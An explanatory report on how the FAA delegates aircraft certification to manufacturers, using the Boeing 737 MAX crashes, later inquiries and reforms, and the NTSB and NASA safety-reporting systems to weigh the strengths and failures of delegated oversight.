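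The government had also authorised whole organisations since 1956, under a series of separate schemes. In 1998 an advisory committee with industry members recommended a single broad scheme, which the FAA adopted in a 2005 rule as Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA the FAA authorises a unit inside the company. The company chooses the unit's members using FAA-approved procedures, and an FAA team supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years. The FAA therefore deals less directly with the individual engineers who sign the findings.

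Boeing switched to ODA in 2009. When the Special Committee reported, Boeing's unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. The FAA's Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliners, had about 40 staff in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, though other FAA offices help with the work. By then Boeing could certify designs, production and individual aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Twelve other manufacturers, out of about 1,600 that the FAA oversaw, could also certify their own designs.

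National totals are harder to interpret. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) counts about 13,600 designees, including the doctors who examine pilots. The Special Committee gives about 7,500 designees, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. Congress told the FAA in 2012 and again in 2018 to delegate more, then changed course in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

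The simplest explanation for delegation is that regulators have too few staff. Another is that even a well-staffed regulator would still lack knowledge that only the designers have. This argument starts with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and thought that scientists rely on it too.

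In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. Other scientists had published papers on the design, but no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had a working one, and some failed even with that help. The published instructions left out details that their writers did not realise mattered.

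Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, showed in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) that aircraft designers depend not only on physics but also on test data, rules of thumb and a sense, acquired on earlier projects, of which solutions are likely to work.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applied the idea to a technology whose basic physics is widely known. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner expected bomb design to be so simple that he advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering work that the physicists had expected to be simpler. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no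 successors, some of the ability to make nuclear weapons would disappear. A country that wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the process, even if it had the old documents.

### Choosing where to hit an engine with a bird

Downer uses a jet engine test to show why this matters to the FAA. Birds sometimes fly into engines, so engine makers must fire birds from a cannon into a running engine to show that it can handle the impact. Since engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, the FAA wants each test to reproduce the worst likely collision, which means the bird must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable.

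Someone has to decide where the bird should hit the engine in a bird-strike test. In most modern airliner engines the critical factor is the stress on the front edge of a fan blade, but in others it may be stress at the blade's root, or how far the blade bends or twists. The critical factor can also change if the bird is heavier or faster. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, roughly that of an aircraft taking off or landing, when most collisions happen. Critics wanted 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots a blade is more likely to take the largest slice of the bird at the worst angle, but the pilots' union doubted this.

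A test report can record the bird's weight and speed and the damage to the engine, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether the engineers aimed at the right place. That choice depends on the engineers' experience of how such blades fail, and it is one of thousands the FAA must deal with across the aircraft's parts and tests.

Downer argues that the FAA copes by judging the people who make these decisions, a practice he calls second-order regulation. FAA engineers may not be able to design a fan blade, but they know enough to talk to those who can. By working with designees, they hear which engineers their colleagues respect and which projects those colleagues worry about. If well-regarded engineers had serious doubts about a design, the FAA would probably find out. In 1998 a National Research Council committee similarly advised the FAA to concentrate on the competence and integrity of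 manufacturers' design teams and spend less effort looking for faults in particular designs.

Downer's account of how regulators work is convincing, but it relies mainly on official reports and conversations with engineers and regulators, and it does not measure how often regulators judge people correctly. The method also assumes that engineers can speak freely and that the FAA hears them.

Supporters of delegation respond to the conflict of interest by arguing that crashes ruin manufacturers. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and few bought its successor. The company eventually merged with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer's survival may depend on selling a new aircraft on time, and an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. In a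 later paper, Downer warns against assuming that aviation's success will carry over to nuclear power, because engineers manage reliability in aviation in ways specific to that industry.

### Can anyone else learn it?

Tacit knowledge is a strong argument for involving the designers, since an inspector who had only the paperwork could not reliably choose where the bird should hit. But the argument does not show that outsiders can never learn, and some of the evidence for it suggests that they can. The laboratories Collins studied built their lasers once they had spent time with the right people. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition from MacKenzie and Spinardi that also allows for this, since it rules out only entirely impersonal ways of passing tacit knowledge on.

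Know-how can therefore move when people change jobs, go on secondment or work on a project together. The FAA already hires from industry. The Special Committee objects that these recruits lose touch with new technology after some years in government. That is a good reason to send them back to industry for a while or to keep hiring, but a weaker reason to let the manufacturer judge its own work.

Some tacit knowledge also becomes explicit with enough effort. Pilots once called an aircraft's handling good or bad without being able to say exactly what they meant. Vincenti describes how American engineers and test pilots spent about 25 years, up to 1943, turning those impressions into measurable requirements that designers could follow and customers could check. Government researchers did much of this work.

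The United States has had two rival nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, so each could examine the other's work. Washington Monthly reports that at the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the design of Los Alamos's W88 warhead and judged it unsafe. They turned out to be wrong, despite their relevant experience. The rivalry does make it easier for outsiders to hear about each laboratory's weaknesses. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studies the laboratories, describes how they later tried to train new designers with simulations and old test records, because they could no longer test bombs by exploding them.

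The FAA's record suggests that its ignorance comes partly from a lack of money and training. Downer reports that a 1989 internal review found that staff did not know the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. Delegation was heaviest in the branches that dealt with advanced computer systems, where designees handled an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, and lightest in slower-moving fields such as aircraft structures. The difference should have been smaller if the only barrier were that outsiders cannot understand an aircraft.

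The FAA also set up a corps of in-house specialists to rebuild its expertise. It identified 23 fields in which it needed a specialist, but authorised only 11 posts and filled 8. A later review of 90 certification engineers found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Downer believes that the FAA would be badly placed even with unlimited resources. He may be right about the newest systems, but the FAA's resources were clearly limited, so this evidence cannot settle the point.

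Cost is the better objection. A former aviation engineer told Downer that the alternative would be a government organisation as large as the aircraft and engine makers themselves. But the FAA could try to match the manufacturers only where a mistake would be most dangerous. It already does something like this with its Technical Advisory Boards, which FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes as groups of specialists from inside and outside the agency who have no other part in the project. The boards examine a proposed design for features whose failure could be catastrophic.

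The argument from tacit knowledge also does not support the strong claim that outsiders need little access. If people can learn how a design works only by spending time with its designers, outsiders need more time inside the company to check it. The argument also has no bearing on who should hold the test data or decide what to publish, since measurements are easy to copy.

### "Appropriate and effective"

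The Special Committee called delegation an "appropriate and effective" tool and advised the FAA to keep using it. It argued that a system run entirely by government staff would fall behind industry's expertise and create a backlog of approvals. With designees doing routine checks, FAA engineers can concentrate on new technology and the most serious risks.

The committee rejected the label "self-certification". It pointed out that designees must act independently of their employers when they work for the FAA, and that the FAA can withdraw their authority at any time. A company with an ODA unit must also protect it from pressure over budgets and schedules, for example by letting members report problems anonymously. But the committee accepted that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety, and asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure on these units.

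Its main evidence of effectiveness was the safety record. Deaths on American air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The starting point exaggerates the trend, because the ValuJet and TWA crashes killed 340 people in 1996. Delegation was also widespread by then, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much delegation contributed. The figures still show that flying can be very safe in a country that delegates heavily.

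The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said that its job was not to find fault. This approach probably helped engineers speak freely about the process, but it was a poor way to find out whether a manager had pressured a designee.

Critics accept much of the argument about expertise but draw a different conclusion from it. A regulator that relies on a company for its knowledge is badly placed to overrule the company. This is one cause of what economists call regulatory capture, where an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. Delegation can also lead to more delegation, because FAA engineers get less practice when designees make the findings, which gives the agency more reason to delegate the next one. MacKenzie and Spinardi's warning about weapons designers who stop designing could apply equally to inspectors who delegate their work.

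Government auditors had found weak oversight before the 737 MAX crashes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many staff it needed to supervise ODA units. Company employees were also doing much of the certification work at suppliers' factories, about a quarter of which were abroad, with little or no FAA oversight. By 2017 GAO judged that the FAA had carried out its plan to improve the scheme. In a law review article written after the crashes, Almond argues that the FAA's oversight when it certified the 737 MAX fell short of US obligations under international law. Almond's proposals include closer supervision of designees and better training for the FAA engineers who oversee them.

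Reliance on insiders also influences which dangers a regulator studies. Downer notes that engineers and the FAA tend to think of a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Yet by common estimates about 80 per cent of American airline accidents are survivable, and fire, smoke or fumes cause about three-quarters of the deaths in survivable crashes. For decades, campaigners have asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines resist because of the cost and the risk of frightening passengers, and the FAA has not required most of this equipment.

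## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification that failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, flight-control software acting on a false sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, after delegating many of the compliance findings, including some about that software, to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

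### The software and its single sensor

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, a 1967 design. Boeing wanted larger, more fuel-efficient engines, but they would fit under the low wing only if they sat higher and further forward. In that position they tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. The pilot's control column then feels lighter when the FAA's handling rules require it to get heavier. If the angle grows too steep, the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift.

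Boeing dealt with this by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The control column then felt much as it did in older 737s, which also helped airlines move their pilots to the MAX with little extra training.

At first MCAS activated only in steep turns at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It dropped the g-force condition, because a gentle stall doesn't produce a high g-force. It also raised the limit on each MCAS stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

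After these changes, a single vane on the side of the nose could set off MCAS. The MAX has two of these vanes, which measure the angle of attack, but the software used only one on each flight. If that vane stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. It also reset whenever the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, and could then push it down again. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in the summary of its review of the aircraft.

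### Four seconds to react

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. FAA guidance allows a hazardous failure no more than about once in ten million flight hours. A catastrophic failure must be rarer still, and no single fault may cause one. So if Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one vane.

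Boeing gave an MCAS fault milder ratings, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. In 2019 the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the system. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes Boeing's reasoning. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice the fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing reasoned that in four seconds it would move the stabiliser little more than one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. A full movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds.

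The three-second figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights that dates to at least 1968, and the reviewers found no studies to support it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for emergencies that the pilots expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to correct it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight knows neither and may face several alarms at once.

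In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and counter a false activation and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but Boeing had even less evidence for its four-second assumption. Some of its designees knew about the test and did not tell the FAA.

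Boeing did not hold MCAS itself to the limit of one failure in ten million hours, even for a failure it rated hazardous. It factored in the one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions at the time. By this calculation, MCAS could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still comply. The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard approach.

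### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more of them as the project went on. The safety documents on MCAS were among the items the FAA first kept and later delegated.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reconstructed the events in 2020. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. FAA staff who took part in the test flights knew about the changes. But according to Courthouse News, the agency's certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

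The international reviewers found similar problems in the paperwork. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, Boeing mostly revised its old documents, which left the description of MCAS scattered among several of them. It did not update some of the plans and safety assessments when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The reviewers concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents they had which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

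Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, with the FAA's agreement. As a result, the FAA group that set the training requirements did not fully understand what the system did. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS.

The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on the new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pilots move with the control column.

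### Two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, with 189 people on board. A faulty vane had repeatedly set off MCAS while the pilots tried to hold the nose up.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a software fix. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

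Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots knew about the first accident, but the procedure in the directive was harder to follow than it looked. They could cut power to the stabiliser with a pair of switches, but if they did so before bringing it back into position, they had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft goes faster. The international reviewers later found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

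China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA followed three days after the second crash (House Transportation Committee, 2020). A better-trained crew might have saved either aircraft, and some critics pointed to the pilots' responses and training, but Boeing had rated the hazard on the assumption that ordinary crews would cope.

### What the inquiries said about delegation

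The international reviewers wrote that delegating even a large share of the work "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly. They noted that most aviation authorities delegate. On the MAX, though, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

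They gave several reasons why the FAA was so poorly placed. The office supervising Boeing had 24 engineers, some of them possibly beginners, and only two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme. These engineers had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing and also supervise a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The agency also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people use and misunderstand machines.

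Part of the problem was the Changed Product Rule, which has little to do with delegation. Under this rule, a new version of an old aircraft must meet current standards mainly in the areas the manufacturer has changed. The FAA therefore certified the MAX under a mixture of standards, some dating from 1967. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that it didn't require anyone to analyse how all the changes worked together. Each change could look acceptable by itself, even though the engines, the software, the alarms and the pilots all affected one another.

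The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, told Reuters that the American system was "not broken" but needed improvement (AVweb, *Review Panel*). The leaders of the House investigation were harsher. In February 2021 the chair of the aviation subcommittee called the certification process "deeply flawed" (House Transportation Committee, 2021).

That comment came after the second report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

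### Pressure on the designees

Designees can find fault with their employer's design only if the employer lets them work freely. The international reviewers found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversees Boeing had reached the same conclusion after interviewing them. The House committee cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the designees who responded perceived such pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

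Members of Boeing's unit also faced barriers to talking to the FAA. They had to try to resolve any concern within the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly about technical questions, but only to better understand one of its documented methods, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. This undermines part of Downer's defence of delegation, that the FAA can learn whom and what to worry about by working with designees. It can't do that if designees must report to a company unit whenever they speak to the FAA.

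The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) collects the accounts of seven people who had worked at Boeing, the engine maker GE or the FAA. Richard Kucera, a former GE engineer, said he had to both prepare engines for a test and conduct the test on the FAA's behalf. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, alleged that Boeing had withheld or concealed flaws in the MAX's older system for alerting the crew.

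These accounts need some caution, because the committee's Democratic staff published them and people who contact a Senate committee are not a representative sample of engineers. One account also concerns a failure by FAA managers rather than designees. An FAA engineer wanted a fireproof enclosure for the lithium-ion battery on another Boeing airliner, the 787, and warned FAA managers of the risk of a catastrophic fire. The managers did not listen, and the FAA certified the aircraft without the enclosure. After batteries caught fire in service, the agency required a steel box that vented outside the aircraft.

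### The 2020 act

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which left delegation in place but gave the FAA closer control over it. The agency must now approve individual members of a company's ODA unit and assign its own advisers to deal with them directly, as it did with individual designees before ODA. Before the FAA delegates findings on a safety-critical design feature, its staff must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, which for the MAX would have included the four-second assumption.

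Congress also made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. It gave employees of manufacturers and their suppliers whistleblower protection similar to that of airline staff. It required the FAA to start writing a rule that would make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. When the FAA asked for views on such a requirement in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to be small.

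The agency was slow to carry out some of this. It missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. The inspector general's summary page still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

Meanwhile Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both vanes and to act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency had one of its Technical Advisory Boards examine the new version. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. But Senate Commerce Committee staff investigated and concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots during this period. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the original assumption about that reaction time had been wrong.

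### The 2024 expert panel

The 2020 act also required a panel of outside experts to examine companies that held ODAs for airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its report for the FAA, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations based on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

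In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to help unit members with concerns. The panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still punish unit members through their pay or furlough ranking. Safety messages from senior managers did not match what other employees described, and many interviewees doubted that they could report problems without being punished.

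The panel had unusually good access, but its members signed confidentiality agreements with Boeing and the FAA and had to leave proprietary material out of the report. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. These conditions may have made employees more guarded. If so, the panel's findings on retaliation more likely understate the problem than exaggerate it.

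### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, the piece that fills an unused emergency exit, soon after taking off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA's surveillance.

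The MCAS fault was in the design, so every MAX had it, while the door plug fault was in one aircraft that Boeing had not built to its design. Boeing delivered that aircraft in October 2023, when the FAA itself was issuing all airworthiness certificates for the MAX. So the agency's own final check missed the problem, probably because the cabin lining already hid the missing bolts.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, but the FAA also alleged interference with the independence of safety officials. It said that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a MAX that the member had judged did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Boeing later paid the fine without any public announcement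 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The Senate committee put Boeing's costs from the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion, so a fine of this size is unlikely to deter it much.

### Who signs for what since 2019

Boeing lost and regained only the power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, which news reports often describe as the power to "certify its own planes". The FAA did not withdraw Boeing's ODA, and in May 2025 it renewed it for three years.

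| Date | Airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft | Approval of designs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Boeing can issue them | FAA approves the MAX 8 |
| 2019 | FAA takes over for the 737 MAX, after the crashes | |
| 2022 | FAA takes over for the 787, because of production faults | |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks | |
| July 2026 | Boeing may again issue all of them | |
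| August 2026 | | FAA approves the MAX 7 |
| October 2026 | | FAA approves the MAX 10 |

When the FAA (2025) began the alternate weeks, it argued that they would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether workers could report problems without fear of retribution. The door-plug accident lends some support to this argument, because an inspector on the factory floor is more likely to notice missing bolts than one who sees the finished aircraft. The risk is that Boeing's signatories will face pressure over delivery dates, as the fine suggested they had before.

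In July 2026 the FAA told Congress that months of review had shown "consistent production quality", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes*. Boeing regained full authority over the certificates on 20 July, while it was increasing production.

New designs took longer to approve. The MAX 10, the largest version, made nearly 1,000 test flights before the FAA approved it. AVweb reports that it is the first airliner to be certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, including its stricter rules on safety assessments and human factors. It has an improved system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have the improved protections, and airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly.

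The inspector general is also auditing how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (*airliners.de*).

### Did delegation fail, or the FAA's oversight of it?

Much of what went wrong would have been dangerous even without designees. The assumption about reaction times came from the FAA's guidance. Boeing's technical pilots misled FAA staff whose work had not been delegated, and the agency itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash. The later door plug failure showed that FAA approval does not guarantee safety. This evidence favours the view that the FAA failed to oversee delegation properly, as does the fact that foreign authorities with good safety records also delegate.

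Other evidence counts against delegation itself. Designees who knew about the ten-second test had a duty to act for the FAA, but they did not tell the agency about it. Supervisors could affect their pay and careers, and company procedures discouraged direct contact with the regulator. Better staffing at the FAA would not have removed those pressures, although it might have made it harder for designees to stay silent.

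The FAA decides which findings to make itself according to how new and how risky a feature is, but it learns most of this from the manufacturer. Boeing's documents made MCAS look like a modest addition to a familiar aircraft, so the FAA had little reason to keep the safety work for itself. Taking back the review of the MCAS documents would not have been enough, because they left out what the FAA most needed to know. The FAA needed engineers who spent time on the project early, understood the system and could talk to its designers without going through Boeing's managers.

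The case is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on designees to tell the regulator what is wrong than against letting them do routine checks. The reviewers' statement about delegation holds only if the FAA is adequately involved, which for a novel system may mean knowing nearly as much as the designers do. In such cases, delegation saves the agency far less work than it does for an ordinary wing bracket.

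Michel Merluzeau, an aerospace analyst, suggested to FlightGlobal that independent companies could stand between the FAA and manufacturers, with salaries high enough to attract experts the agency can't hire. Their engineers would not depend on Boeing for promotion. But if Boeing chose and paid the company, it would have the same motive for leniency that Stein and colleagues found in private auditing, and its engineers would still need Boeing to tell them what had changed.

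## Accident investigators, NASA and shared flight data

The FAA understood the 737 MAX poorly because most of what it knew about the design came from Boeing. Other organisations that study aviation safety don't build or fly airliners, so they also need facts from manufacturers, airlines and pilots, who may lose money or a licence by supplying them. American accident investigators, NASA and a joint programme of the FAA and the industry each get those facts in a different way.

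### An investigator that cannot regulate

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as serious railway, road, pipeline and marine accidents. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Crash investigators may have to examine whether the FAA's rules were too weak, so they could end up criticising their own department. A 1974 law therefore made the NTSB a separate agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has this conflict, because it investigates events at plants that it also regulates.

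The president appoints the NTSB's five board members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board cannot change rules. It works mainly by sending recommendations to regulators, companies and others who can act. According to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006), the board had issued over 12,000 recommendations by 2006, and about 83 per cent had led to acceptable improvements. That is a high rate for advice nobody has to follow, but some changes took many years. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in 1996, the NTSB made its first recommendations about the tanks within five months. The FAA proposed a first rule on fuel tanks in 1999, but it did not propose requiring the new technology that makes their vapour less flammable until 2005, and then only on certain airliners.

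Separating the two jobs also lets the investigator recommend what would save lives on an aircraft while the regulator weighs the wider effects. The NTSB wanted airlines to put children under two in safety seats. The FAA refused to require this, arguing that some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and that driving is more dangerous.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year. It cannot keep an expert on every aircraft, so under the party system it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and others to supply specialists, who report to the NTSB during the investigation. The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that each group of specialists works under an NTSB investigator, who writes a factual report that the parties check for accuracy.

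The parties take no part in the analysis. They can submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the public file, but NTSB staff analyze the evidence and the five board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. A Boeing engineer on a crash investigation therefore contributes knowledge of the design but, unlike a Boeing designee, does not make the decision.

Critics object that a company can influence an investigation's conclusion by controlling the information investigators receive. In the TWA 800 inquiry, the NTSB asked Boeing for any information about heating in the 747's centre fuel tank, and Boeing's airliner division replied that it had no such test data. But Boeing's military division had studied overheating in that tank for the Air Force in 1980, on a military version of the 747. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999) reports that a Boeing librarian found the study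 during a clear-out in December 1997, and that the military division passed it to the Air Force, which it considered the study's owner. The NTSB first heard of the study at an Air Force meeting in March 1999 and received the full text that June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

Boeing's airliner officials admitted that they should have found the study in 1996 and blamed human error in the search. In a press release, Boeing (1999) stressed that GAO had found no evidence of a conspiracy to withhold it. Even without the study, the NTSB had already warned about heat in the tanks, so the delay probably slowed its work rather than leading it to the wrong cause. Its chairman thought the NTSB might have made its recommendations sooner if it had received the study during a 1990 inquiry into a Boeing 737 whose centre tank exploded in Manila.

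An earlier case gives some support to both sides. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 crashed in Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and investigators suspected either the wind or the rudder. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports that rudder parts went missing for months while Boeing and United were examining them, and turned up at a United building. Although the NTSB considered this an honest mistake, it publicly criticised the two companies for finding another 737 with rudder trouble and running tests before telling investigators. But Boeing's own tests later showed that the rudder could jam, and the company took this result to the NTSB and paid well over $100 million to fix the aircraft.

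The main defence of the party system is that the parties have opposing interests. An airline would like the cause to be the aircraft, and the manufacturer would like it to be the crew, so each has a reason to challenge the other's account. This check works best on facts that both can see. No rival could have pointed out the fuel-tank study, because only Boeing and the Air Force had it. The NTSB can subpoena records, but in 1999 it rarely did because it preferred to rely on cooperation. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that party members had delayed, shaded the truth or misled "all the time".

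Rival parties can also lobby the board itself. After an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York in 2001, the airline and Airbus both lobbied board members hard, according to Ellen Engleman Conners, a former NTSB chairman, who said this delayed the investigation but did not change the result of any inquiry. With two members dissenting, the board listed the design of the rudder controls ahead of the airline's pilot training among the causes, reversing the order its staff had proposed. Elias notes that the new order matched the report's recommendations, so the vote does not prove that the lobbying worked.

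The NTSB commissioned the research institute RAND to review the arrangement. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite its conflicts of interest. It called for the NTSB to draw more on government laboratories and universities. Six years later, experts from these institutions still mostly played a supporting role.

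The door-plug accident of 2024 showed how much the NTSB depends on a party to its investigation, even when that party breaks the rules. That June, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause, which Boeing had agreed not to do. The NTSB (2024) complained in a letter to the company that some of what she said was inaccurate or new to its investigators. It cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing. But it kept Boeing as a party, and it could not fine the company because it has no enforcement powers.

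### The reports that pilots send to NASA

Accident investigators usually arrive after people have died, while pilots often know about a hazard earlier. In December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. The NTSB learned that six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

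The FAA wanted pilots everywhere to report such near misses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised pilots would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run it since April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else who sees something unsafe can send NASA a report. An analyst reads it and removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA warns the responsible organisation if the hazard looks urgent, and puts many of the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish the sender, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it usually waives the penalty if the person responsible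 reported it to NASA within ten days. This waiver does not cover deliberate violations.

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the system's newsletter. It usually receives over 10,000 reports a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

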